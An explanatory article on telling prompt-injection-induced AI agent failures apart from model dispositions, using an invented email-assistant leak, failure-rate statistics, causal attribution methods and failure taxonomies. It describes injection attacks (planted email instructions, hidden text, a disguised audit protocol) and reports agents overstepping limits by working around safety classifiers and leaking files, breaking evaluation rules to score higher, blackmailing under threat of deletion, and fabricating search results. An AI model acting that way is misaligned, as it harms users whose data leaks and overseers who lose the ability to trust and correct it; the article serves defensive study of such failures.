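# Telling environment-induced failures of AI agents apart from the agent's own dispositions

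## Agents, environments and injected content

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and using each result to decide what to do next. Agents sometimes do harm that nobody asked for, such as deleting data or sending a private file to a stranger. The cause may lie in the agent's environment, which is everything it reads or acts on outside the model itself: its instructions, files, web pages, tool results and stored memory. An attacker may have planted text there to steer the agent. The cause may also be a disposition of the model, roughly a tendency to act in a certain way across many environments, in which case the same harm can occur without an attacker. Often both contribute, and attributing a failure means finding out how much each did. Developers need to know this to choose the right repair, since filtering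 incoming email won't fix a model that cuts corners even when its email contains no planted text.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes the harness as the program that controls what the model sees, which tools it can call and when the work continues. The harness usually also enforces permissions, for example by asking the user before a payment goes out. Its design affects results a good deal. The paper cites an experiment by Lewis (2026), who kept the model and 169 programming tasks fixed and changed only how the harness managed the model's limited context. The number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72.

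The loop itself is simple to write down. In a notation adapted from He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, the model at step t receives a context

H_t = (T, A_1 … A_{t−1}, O_1 … O_{t−1})

where T is the task (with any standing instructions from the developer), the A's are the agent's past actions and the O's are its past observations, meaning whatever came back after each action. The model then draws its next action:

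A_t ~ π(· | H_t)

The policy, π, is the model treated as a rule that gives every possible next action a probability, given the context. The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". An action can contain text and any number of tool calls, each with a function name and its arguments. The harness runs the calls, collects the results as O_t and adds A_t and O_t to the context to form H_{t+1}. The model then draws its next action. The loop stops when the model produces an action with no tool call, typically a final answer or a question to the user. A run's trajectory is its full record, from the first instruction to the last observation.

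In this picture, the policy stays the same throughout a run, so the environment can affect the agent only by changing the context, H_t.

### A stranger's message in the mailbox

In an invented example, an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the day's unread messages. The assistant can list and open messages, read attachments and forward mail, and the company's standing instructions forbid sending confidential files outside the company. One message, from the finance department, has a long confidential report attached. Another, from a stranger, has an ordinary greeting followed by instructions for whatever software processes the mailbox. These tell it to forward the finance report to an outside document-conversion service, where the stranger can collect it. The assistant opens the messages in turn, the stranger's text enters its context as one more observation, and a step later the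 assistant forwards the report. We will call this the injected run.

Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the attacker never talks to the agent, but places text in material that the agent will read while fulfilling a user's harmless request. *Who Is Your Agent Serving? (2026)* defines the attack by a mismatch of authority. The author of a web page has the right to decide what the page contains, but not what a visiting agent does next. The same paper credits Greshake and colleagues (2023) with an early demonstration. The broader term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

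David C's post also explains why the attack works. In the older attack that the title mentions, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by making the database treat whatever arrives through the form as data and never as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the employee's request and the stranger's message as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and uses all of them in the same way, to predict what comes next. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions inside documents. In David C's view, this adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and injection may never have a complete fix like the one for the database attack.

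In the notation above, the attacker replaces an observation O_t with a doctored one, O′_t. The context becomes H′_{t+1}, and the model draws its next action from π(· | H′_{t+1}). The policy π is unchanged, but the new context makes the model more likely to forward the report. An injected failure therefore always depends partly on how the model responds, and a different model with the same mailbox might have ignored the message.

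Third-party text often steers an agent legitimately. He and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob otherwise. The page's language then determines who gets the email, as the user wanted. If text on the page gets the agent to email Carol instead, that is injection. A more difficult case is a user who tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that strangers can edit. The user has given authority to whoever edits the file, and He and colleagues exclude such cases from what their defence is meant to stop.

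Howard (2026) gives a harmless demonstration in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*. Howard gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. One version of the file contained an extra problem that was invisible on the page but that software could extract. Given that version, both assistants solved the hidden problem along with the printed ones. Criminals use the method too. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that an attacker using email doesn't need to pick a victim, since one message sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that follows its instructions.

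### The same tool call without the stranger

In the clean run, the assistant works on the same mailbox without the stranger's message. The finance report is still there, and the assistant's attachment reader returns only ten pages of it at a time. The employee's contacts include the address of the same conversion service, which the employee once used for a public brochure. The service returns any document as plain text in one piece. Although nobody suggested it, the assistant forwards the confidential report to the service, gets the text and finishes the summary in far fewer steps. The log ends in the same tool call as in the injected run, with the same function, file and recipient.

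The clean run is a made-up example, but agents do behave this way. While monitoring Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic says these and similar cases made up under 0.01% of monitored completions, and judges that they "were aimed at completing the user's task" and served no independent goal.

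In a case that outsiders can check, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. The agents worked in containers with no network access except to the model, so nobody outside could insert a message during a run. In 10 of 312 runs, the delivered program broke the written rules on data, either by training on a file meant only for evaluation or by computing features from the batch it was supposed to score. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores overall. The shortcut helped the agents score well, much as the conversion service helps in the clean run. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka make no claim about intent, and it is impossible to tell from their data whether the agents misread the rules or disregarded them.

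*From Agent Traces to Trust (2026)*, a survey of ways to trace what influenced an agent, gives an example nearly identical to the two email logs. A plain log can show that an agent fetched a web page and later called an email tool, but it may not show whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user's instruction or the model's own reasoning. In the injected run, the log includes the stranger's message, but the assistant might have forwarded the report without it, since the attachment reader was just as slow in that run and the conversion service was also in the contacts. A log that looks clean also doesn't prove that no one planted anything, as Howard's invisible quiz problem shows.

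The model's written reasoning can be a useful lead on what caused the tool call, but it isn't guaranteed to be accurate. Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text might include the stranger's request in the injected run and a complaint about the slow attachment reader in the clean run. But the model produces it in the same way as the tool call. In the notation of He and colleagues, it is part of the action A_t, which is drawn from π. They warn that an agent already under an attacker's influence can generate a plausible justification after the fact. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

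To tell the two runs apart, the investigator needs to know whether the assistant would still forward the report if the stranger's message were removed, and whether it would do so if the attachment reader were fast. A transcript can't show this because it records only what happened. The obvious test is to change the mailbox and run the assistant again, but the assistant may act differently on a second run even if nobody changes anything.

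### A failure is a rate

The model draws each action at random from π, so the same agent can produce different trajectories on the same task. Early differences grow because each action enters the context for the next one and determines what the agent reads. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect over 60,000 runs. They ran six combinations of model and harness ten times each, at two randomness settings, on a standard set of 500 software repair tasks. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten runs with the same setup.

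The spread is much wider for single tasks. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% on all five. Five attempts would therefore typically include both a success and a failure for more than a third of the tasks. *SaaS-Bench (2026)* tested agents on business software, and one Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in another.

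Temperature is a setting that governs how often a model picks a less likely token. Repeated runs differ even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely one. Bjarnason and colleagues found as much variation at temperature 0 as at the usual settings, and in some configurations more. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) attributes part of this variation to rounding errors that depend on how many other requests a server processes in the same batch. A model on a local machine that handled one request at a time, with a fixed random seed, replayed exactly. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists further sources of variation in the agent's surroundings: ambiguous task wording, tool errors, delays, and the harness's rules for retrying or giving up.

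Prompt injection also succeeds only some of the time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 email attack on ChatGPT, disguised as a routine follow-up about a restructuring, that worked 50% of the time in testing with one particular user request. On a benchmark of 1,804 attacks by the testing company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that an attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 in one attempt, 0.7% in ten and 1.0% in fifteen. After fifteen attempts, the rate was 4.8% for the older Claude Opus 5 and between 24% and 53% for most models from other developers. These figures describe whole systems rather than models alone, since safety classifiers passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model. Even so, the gaps are large enough to show that the text of an attack does little on its own to determine whether it succeeds.

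For the email assistant, this means comparing two probabilities. Let p(with) be the probability that a run ends with the report forwarded when the stranger's message is in the mailbox, and p(without) the same probability when the message is missing and all else is equal. The single injected run and the single clean run show only that neither probability is zero. Suppose an investigator runs each mailbox 100 times. If the assistant forwards the report 40 times with the message and never without it, the message made the difference. If it forwards the report 40 times in both cases, the message made no difference. If the counts are 40 with the message and 5 without, the assistant is already somewhat inclined to take the shortcut and the message makes forwarding eight times as frequent, so both the attacker and the model contribute to the failure.

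Small numbers of re-runs tend to miss rare failures. The flight-delay agents broke the rules in about 3.2% of runs. If that chance were the same in every run, ten fresh runs would show no violation roughly 72% of the time, and an investigator who had removed some suspicious text beforehand would wrongly credit the removal. Even after 100 runs without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. At one failure in 10,000, the ceiling Anthropic gives for its monitored cases, an investigator would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. But that ceiling is an average over many kinds of work, and the rate could be far higher in a mailbox with a slow attachment reader and a handy conversion service.

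## What it means to blame the agent or the environment

In the last example, the assistant failed 40% of the time with the stranger's message and 5% of the time without it. The difference shows how much the message matters, but not whether the assistant was sound and came under attack, or was gullible in a way that some attacker was bound to exploit eventually. To decide, an investigator needs a definition of a disposition and a rule for reaching a verdict from the failure rates.

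Blaming the agent or the environment here means saying that it caused the failure, as when an engineer blames a crash on a cracked valve without thinking the valve is guilty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, causing harm is also neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility, which only people and institutions can bear. The stranger did wrong by sending the message even if every assistant ignores it, and the developer may still have to repair a model that obeyed it.

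### Dispositions, mimics and masks

Fragility is a disposition, so a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On the simplest definition, an object is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes cases in which this definition gives the wrong answer. A glass may be packed so well that it wouldn't break when struck, but it is still fragile. Philosophers call the packing a mask. In the opposite case, from the philosopher David Lewis, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a person who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. The person is a mimic, an outside factor that produces the behaviour without the disposition.

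An agent's environment can also mask or mimic a disposition. Suppose the harness blocks all mail to addresses outside the company. The assistant's record will show no leaks, even if the model tries to use the conversion service whenever the attachment reader is slow. The block masks this tendency, which will reappear if someone moves the model to a harness without the block. The stranger's message can mimic a tendency to leak. If an assistant that never sends files out unprompted forwards the report because it follows an instruction in the message, anyone who looks only at the tool call will wrongly conclude that it has a habit of leaking.

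One repair replaces the single conditional with a proportion. On Manley and Wasserman's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which something strikes it. Each case is a scenario specified in enough detail to settle the outcome. The glass qualifies because most of the cases don't involve packing, and a steel bar doesn't qualify even if a few involve a saboteur. The account also allows degrees, since one object can break in more cases than another. It suits agents well because, if the model's random draws count as part of the scenario, the proportion is the failure rate.

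The main objection to the proportion account is that there are infinitely many cases and nobody knows how to weigh them. Evaluators of agents face the same problem when they decide how many test mailboxes have slow attachment readers, because the failure rate depends on that choice. A claim about a disposition should therefore include the range of cases it covers, for example "forwards confidential files in about 30% of runs on mailboxes with a slow reader, with nobody suggesting it". Gebharter (2021) points out in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* that no conditional account yet deals with all the counterexamples satisfactorily, but the proportion account is good enough for agents as long as the evaluator states the range.

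Some philosophers reply to Lewis's example of a mimic that the dish is disposed to break when struck near the hater, and only lacks the disposition to break when struck elsewhere. Similarly, an assistant may have no tendency to leak when left alone but a strong tendency to leak when an email contains instructions to do so. The second tendency is susceptibility, the disposition to follow injected content. It meets the same definition as any other disposition, over a range of environments that contain injected content.

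A developer has reason to assign this tendency to the assistant, because a developer can retrain the model but can't control what strangers write. The choice may otherwise seem arbitrary, since the message is just as apt to steer assistants. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, discusses a disc that would cause a sensation of yellow in him if the two came together. One could say that the disc is disposed to influence him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or both, and he thinks it doesn't matter which in simple cases.

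### The but-for argument

After an incident, people who want to clear the agent often argue as follows:

1. The agent failed with X present.
2. Without X, it would not have failed.
3. So X is to blame, and the agent is not.

A log can establish the first premise. The second premise is about a run that never happened, and because agents act somewhat randomly, the evidence for it is a difference in failure rates. The conclusion also depends on assuming that a factor is to blame when removing it would have prevented the failure, and that only one factor can meet that condition.

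The first assumption is the lawyer's "but-for" test. *Causation in the law*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as the most widely used test of causal contribution and reports that critics find it too broad, too narrow or both. Comparing an agent with a more resistant one shows that the second assumption is false. Suppose agent A leaks the report in 60% of runs with the stranger's message and 2% without it, while agent C leaks it in only 2% of runs with the message. Someone can repeat the argument with the agent in place of X. The report leaked with A in charge and almost certainly wouldn't have leaked with C in charge, so A is to blame and the message is not. Both arguments have the same form and true premises, but their conclusions contradict each other.

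*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes yellow shanks, a trait that certain strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees only one turn yellow and concludes that the condition is genetic. Another farmer, who owns only the susceptible strain, feeds some of the birds white corn, sees that they don't turn yellow, and concludes that the cause is diet. Similarly, an AI company that tests ten models on one mailbox containing a malicious email will attribute failures to weak models, while a customer who runs one model on many mailboxes will attribute them to malicious emails.

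Rothman and Greenland also show why the shares of blame needn't add up to 100%. In their invented figures, people who both smoke and drink get head and neck cancer at a rate of 12 per 100,000 a year. The rate would be 3 if they only drank and 4 if they only smoked. Smoking therefore accounts for 75% of their cases and drinking for 67%. These shares add up to more than 100% because many cases needed both. Similarly, of every 60 leaks by agent A with the message, 58 would disappear without the message and 58 would disappear if C replaced A, so each factor accounts for 97% of the leaks.

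The but-for test can miss causes when either of two triggers is enough on its own. Suppose two strangers send similar messages, and either message alone would make the agent forward the report. Removing just one message doesn't prevent the leak, so by the test neither message caused it. Rothman and Greenland's model avoids this result by defining a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that together produce the outcome. An outcome can have several such sets, and here each message completes a different one. An investigator who removes one suspicious item and sees no change should therefore try removing several at once before blaming the model.

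The test is too broad when X merely gives an opportunity. In the clean run, the assistant could forward the report because the conversion service was among the employee's contacts. Without that entry there would have been no leak, but it would be odd to blame the address book and not the assistant. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré hold that ordinary speech separates causes from "mere conditions". *Causation Outside the Law* describes them as holding that this distinction is often a matter of fact and not of legal policy. For agents, it helps to ask whether X favours the harmful action over the harmless alternatives or only makes it available. The contact entry only made forwarding available, since an assistant that would read the report ten pages at a time instead would have had the same entry.

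### What the content contributes

Much of what agents read falls somewhere between a command and a contact entry. If a stranger sends a message ordering the assistant to forward the report, the whole plan comes from the message, and the assistant's fault is obeying a stranger. If the message instead contains a false claim that the conversion service now belongs to the company's own IT department, an assistant that fully respects the rule against sending files outside the company may still break it. Its fault is then believing the claim, which is a small fault if it had no way to check.

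Other messages give a reason but no instruction. A colleague might write, truthfully, that the attachment reader is slow and the conversion service returns any document in one piece. An assistant that follows the rule would note the tip and keep reading, so if this one forwards the report, the model itself chose to put speed above confidentiality. The contact entry contributes the least, because the assistant has to come up with both the idea and the reason. In general, the less the content contributes to a failure, the more we can learn from that failure about what the same model would do elsewhere.

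Attackers can disguise a command as information about how a company operates. He et al. give an example in which a document describes a company protocol. After a new colleague joins the chat system, someone must collect the messages from all channels and send them to an outside address for an audit. The text contains no override phrase, and an injection detector missed it. He et al. therefore classify the agent's tool calls instead of the text. They call a tool call "intent-supported" if the user's task justifies it, and "observation-driven" if it depends on untrusted material influencing the agent more than the task warrants.

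The word "warrants" raises the question of what the user authorised, which re-running the agent cannot answer. In the earlier example, a user tells an agent to complete a to-do list that strangers can edit. If a stranger adds "email the finance report to this address" and the agent does it, deleting the line would prevent the leak, as it would in an injection. But here the agent did what its user asked, and the mistake was to delegate the decision to an untrusted file. One could still expect the agent to check before carrying out such a damaging item, particularly if a standing instruction forbids it. An investigator has to read the instructions to judge how far the delegation reached.

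### Three agents and one message

The arithmetic is more useful with a third agent, B, which often forwards the report on its own initiative. The stranger's message makes little difference to how often B does this. The last two columns of the table use formulas explained below.

| Agent | Leaks without the message | Leaks with the message | Chance that the message was necessary for a leak | Chance that adding it would cause a leak |
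|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 97% | 59% |
| B | 30% | 35% | 14% | 7% |
| C | 1% | 2% | 50% | 1% |

The safest combination in the table is C on a clean mailbox, at 1%, and the worst is A with the message, at 60%. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation, can divide this 59-point gap between the agent and the message. To calculate it, we add the factors one at a time, record how much each one changes the result, and average each factor's changes over all possible orders.

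Here there are two orders. Starting from C on a clean mailbox, replacing C with A raises the rate from 1% to 2%, and adding the message then raises it to 60%. The agent gets 1 point and the message 58. In the other order, adding the message to C's mailbox raises the rate from 1% to 2%, and replacing C with A raises it to 60%, so the message gets 1 point and the agent 58. The average is 29.5 points each. (Investigators can also apply the method to the steps of a single run.)

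Despite the even split, fixing either factor would remove nearly all of the problem, not just half. Changing only the agent adds 1 point, and changing only the message adds 1 point. The remaining 57 points appear only when A and the message are both present. Statisticians call this part the interaction, and the Shapley value divides it equally between the two factors by convention.

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 genetics paper, Lewontin (2006) argues that when causes interact to produce an event, it is conceptually impossible to assign each a quantity. When two men each lay bricks for a wall, we can credit each with the number he laid. When one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks says nothing sensible about who built how much of the wall. Geneticists tried to avoid this problem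 by dividing up the variation within a population, but Lewontin objects that the result depends on which genes and environments the population contains.

The Shapley split has the same weakness. If the comparison starts from B on a clean mailbox, the gap to A with the message is 30 points. The split now assigns 31.5 points to the message and minus 1.5 to the agent, because A is much safer than B on a clean mailbox. The agent's share of the blame has fallen from half to below zero, even though A's behaviour hasn't changed.

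Lewontin recommends studying what geneticists call the norm of reaction, a table of the result for every combination of genes and environment. For agents, this means reporting the failure rate for each combination of agent and mailbox, without dividing the total between the two. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) prefer to compare rates using odds rather than percentage points, since a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. The message multiplies the odds of a leak by about 74 for A, 2 for C and 1.3 for B. A still stands out, so its interaction with the message doesn't result from measuring in percentage points.

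### Was the message necessary?

An investigator with one leaked report in hand usually has a narrower question than how to divide a gap. The message was there and the report leaked, so how likely is it that the report would have stayed put without the message? Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity. Writing p1 for the failure rate with the message and p0 for the rate without it, they show that under two assumptions

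probability of necessity = (p1 − p0) / p1

This is (60 − 2)/60, or 97%, for A and (35 − 30)/35, or 14%, for B. If B leaks a report after reading a malicious email, the email probably made no difference, even though a person reading the log would probably suspect it first.

One assumption is no confounding, meaning that nothing else differs systematically between the runs with the message and the runs without it. Ordinary logs often violate this. For example, attackers may write more often to finance departments, whose long reports make an assistant more likely to take shortcuts. An investigator would then attribute shortcuts to the message when the length of the reports caused them. An investigator who copies one mailbox and deletes the message from half the copies avoids this problem.

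The other assumption, monotonicity, is that the message never prevents a leak. Suppose we run 100 scenarios, each specified down to the agent's random draws, both with and without the message. Under monotonicity, B leaks in 30 scenarios either way, in 5 only with the message, and in 65 not at all. So 5 of the 35 leaks with the message would not have happened without it, which is the 14%. If the message can also prevent leaks, that share can be higher. In the extreme case, the message prevents all 30 of the original leaks and causes 35 new ones. The leak rates are still 30% without the message and 35% with it, but the share of leaks that would not have happened without the message is now 100%.

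Without monotonicity, the formula gives only a lower bound. Tian and Pearl's upper bound is the smaller of p1 and 1 − p0, divided by p1, which comes to 100% for all three agents. A's probability of necessity lies between 97% and 100%, so assuming monotonicity hardly matters for A. For B the range is 14% to 100%, so we can infer very little from the two failure rates alone about whether the message was necessary in a particular leak.

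A message could well prevent leaks, because an agent that notices an attack may become more cautious in general. At least one agent has changed its behaviour unexpectedly when it suspected an attack. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers planted defamatory content about Anthropic in the real ones. Anthropic's investigation found that the model had taken the content for a prompt injection, which it was trained to ignore.

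*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) gives bounds that can narrow the range by using known differences between cases. Suppose half of B's mailboxes have a fast attachment reader. In these, B never leaks without the message and leaks in 50% of runs with it. In the other half, where the reader is slow, B leaks in 60% of runs without the message and only 20% with it, because the message makes B more cautious. The overall rates are still 30% without the message and 35% with it. But per 100 runs with the message, 25 of the 35 leaks occur in mailboxes where B never leaks without it. The message was necessary for at least those 25, so the lower bound rises from 14% to 71%.

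A single clean re-run can't replace these calculations, because B will finish it without a leak 70% of the time. Even 100 runs of each kind wouldn't reliably distinguish a 30% leak rate from a 35% one. It takes about 1,400 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The probability of necessity is a poor measure of how vulnerable an agent is. C's is 50%, because the message doubles its failure rate, yet C ignores the message in nearly every run. American courts have often treated a more than doubled risk as the threshold for legal responsibility, which Tian and Pearl consider a conservative reading of "more probable than not". The probability of sufficiency is a better measure of vulnerability. It is the chance that adding the message to a run that would have gone well makes it fail. Under the same assumptions it equals (p1 − p0)/(1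 − p0), which gives 59% for A, 7% for B and 1% for C (last column of the table). Tian and Pearl note that epidemiologists use the same quantity for a population's susceptibility to a risk factor.

### Whether models have dispositions at all

All of this assumes that a model has tendencies that persist across environments. A critic could argue instead that a language model contains many patterns of behaviour, that the context selects one of them, and that it makes no sense to ask what the model is like apart from any context. If an assistant leaks information in one mailbox and not in another, the critic would say it has no underlying disposition to leak or not to leak.

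The critic can draw on a theory from Anthropic, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its initial training text, and that later training refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. In this theory, the result of training is a probability distribution over possible Assistants, with no guarantee of a single coherent character across contexts. What the model reads during a run shifts the distribution further. For example, one kind of attack fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. According to the theory, the attack works because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

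The theory only partly supports the critic, however. A distribution over characters is a property of the model, and it differs between models, which is why A and C respond differently to the same email. Marks and colleagues also discuss experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests then expressed a desire to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. If behaviour depended on context alone, training in one narrow setting shouldn't have carried over to such different ones.

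*If we had a misalignment warning shot* acknowledges that models may lack coherent, human-like motives, so it defines a motivation as any simple factor that helps to explain what a model does in many different contexts. A disposition can be defined the same way. If we say that B tends to take shortcuts when its tools are slow, we mean that this short description predicts what B does in many mailboxes, including ones we didn't use to arrive at it. Requiring it to predict behavior in new mailboxes keeps the definition from being circular, since a label that only restates the incident can't do that.

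Under this definition, whether a model has a given disposition must be tested, and it may not have one. Järviniemi and colleagues describe two explanations for a model that resists being shut down in a test. The model may have a general propensity to preserve itself, or the test may rely on the fact that a carefully built environment can push a model into almost anything. The two explanations predict different behaviour when the evaluator removes only the threat of shutdown. If no simple factor predicts the results, the critic is right about that model and that behaviour. The investigator can still report the failure rate in each environment tested, but has no basis for predicting the rate in a new one.

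### Three verdicts

Before reaching a verdict, an investigator should state what counts as the failure, which content X is under suspicion, what range of environments the verdict will cover and what failure rate would be tolerable. The investigator then needs to make two comparisons, running the same agent without X and comparable agents with X.

A failure is environment-induced if the agent's failure rate is tolerable without a particular feature of the environment, and comparable agents fail about as often as this one when that feature is present. An example is a failure caused by a forged notice that the conversion service belongs to the company, if the notice would deceive every assistant on the market.

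A failure is dispositional if the agent fails at an intolerable rate without X, across the stated range, and adding X makes little difference. B's leaks fit this description if the 30% rate persists when the investigator varies the rest of the mailbox. If the rate falls to zero whenever the attachment reader is fast, B still has a disposition to take shortcuts, but over a narrower range.

A failure is joint if X raises the failure rate substantially and the agent also makes a difference, either because comparable agents resist X or because this one already fails too often without it. A's leaks are joint because A is susceptible to a message that C withstands, even though A almost never leaks without it. The leaks of the assistant that leaks in 40% of runs with the message and 5% without it are also joint, unless its owner finds 5% acceptable. An investigator who has only removed X, and has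 no other agents for comparison, can say that the failure depended on X but can't tell whether it was joint or environment-induced.

X need not come from an attacker. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes work by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs of a scenario that threatened it with deletion. The prompt told the model to analyse its situation and what that implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without this instruction, the rate fell to 18%. If the instruction never prevented blackmail, it was necessary for 79% of the blackmail that occurred when it was present. Few developers would tolerate a rate of 18% without the instruction, so the failure is joint with respect to the instruction. But those runs still included the threat of deletion, and calling the 18% a general disposition to blackmail would require tests without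 that threat. The verdicts also don't establish whether an agent knew it was acting against its user's wishes, which takes different evidence.

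## Taxonomies that sort failures by their source

The three verdicts depend on failure rates, which take many runs to measure. People usually read the log of a single run instead and choose a label for the failure from a list. Several research groups have published such lists, some with benchmarks that test whether a model can choose the right label. The lists disagree about where some common causes belong, and most allow only one source per failure.

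### Source, failure mode and harm

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argues that prompt injection and unauthorised access belong to different categories. Prompt injection is a risk source, meaning a place where danger enters a run, while unauthorised access is a failure mode, meaning a way the agent then misbehaves. Older lists often present the two as alternatives, but one failure can involve both, and either can occur alone. The distinction is easy to lose even in the paper, whose introduction calls unauthorised access a harm before a later chapter treats it as a failure mode.

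AgentDoG labels every failure with one of 8 risk sources, one of 14 failure modes and one of 10 kinds of real-world harm. It calls these dimensions orthogonal because any source can in principle occur with any failure mode and any harm, which makes 1,120 combinations. The sources fall into four families: what the user typed, what the agent observed in its environment, the tools and services it called, and its own internal logic.

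In the injected email run, the source is indirect prompt injection, in the environmental family, and the harm is a breach of confidentiality. The failure mode is harder to choose because forwarding the report fits both "unconfirmed or over-privileged action" and a label for using a harmless tool where doing so breaks a policy. AgentDoG reserves "unauthorized information disclosure" for cases where the agent's text causes the harm without a tool call, so that label doesn't apply here, even though it sounds like the best match.

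The clean run gets the same harm and the same failure mode as the other run, whichever mode the annotator prefers. Only the source label changes, to "inherent agent or LLM failures", a category for flawed reasoning and bad choices that don't come from outside input.

### Ambiguous instructions, corrupted tools and poisoned memories

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four families and eight sources to label agent trajectories. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses only three origins, the user, the environment and the agent, to generate varied training data for a guard model, a model that watches an agent and flags unsafe behaviour. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) keeps the original four families but adds sources for newer kinds of agent. The schemes place three common causes as follows.

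| Cause | AgentDoG and ATBench | JANUS |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | User input in the general description, but none of the specific user labels fits | Agent |
| Tool that returns corrupted results | Tools and services | Environment |
| Poisoned memory | No label of its own; AgentDoG 1.5 adds one under environmental observation | Environment |

An example from *AgentDoG* shows why failures involving ambiguous instructions are hard to classify by source. A user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The contact list has three people with that name, a coworker, a classmate and a gym trainer, and the agent pays the coworker without asking which one the user meant. The taxonomy's general description of user input mentions ambiguous instructions, but the two specific labels under it cover only malicious requests and instructions hidden in the user's prompt. An annotator would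 probably have to choose "inherent agent or LLM failures". JANUS assigns such cases directly to the agent, with separate categories for acting on an unsupported assumption and for failing to ask. That seems better when the agent could easily have asked, because the request made a wrong payment possible but gave the agent no reason to choose the coworker.

The taxonomies differ on corrupted tools mostly in how finely they divide the environment. Separating tools from web pages and documents helps a developer find the supplier of a bad tool, but it creates a borderline case. The stranger's email reached the assistant as the output of a mail tool, so it fits both "indirect prompt injection" and "corrupted tool feedback", which covers tool output containing hidden instructions. The first label is more accurate because the mail tool correctly returned the message it found.

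Whether a bad memory counts as part of the environment can depend on how much of the agent's history an investigator examines. In JANUS, poisoned memory means an attacker's text that persists in the agent's notes and corrupts later decisions. The new label in *AgentDoG 1.5* is broader and includes memory that is merely out of date. Suppose an assistant wrongly notes on Monday that the conversion service belongs to the company, then relies on the note on Friday. Within Friday's run, the note is part of the environment, but someone who reads only Friday's log would miss that the same model wrote it.

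### How reliably people and models name the source

The trajectories in ATBench are synthetic. A planning model receives a source, a failure mode and a harm, and designs a task around them. Other models then write the user's request, the tool results and the agent's replies. When the plan calls for an unsafe run, these models write the agent's failure into the trajectory. The source label therefore records where the generator put the danger. The benchmark tests whether a reader can find that source, but doesn't measure how often any real agent would have failed.

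Even when the source of a failure is planted, readers don't always agree on how to label it. Five reviewers checked all 1,000 trajectories, 497 of which were finally classed as unsafe. They changed only 5 of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts but revised 64 source labels, about one for every eight unsafe trajectories. Separately, three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe trajectories and matched the corrected source label 84.7% of the time. They matched the failure-mode label only 67.3% of the time, which is unsurprising given how many failure modes fit the forwarded report.

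Models do much worse. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was fairly good at telling unsafe trajectories from safe ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of unsafe trajectories it caught, was 76.7 out of 100. But it named the right source in only 33.6% of unsafe trajectories, compared with the 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight labels. The best result, 46.8%, came from a small guard model that the AgentDoG team had trained for this kind of task.

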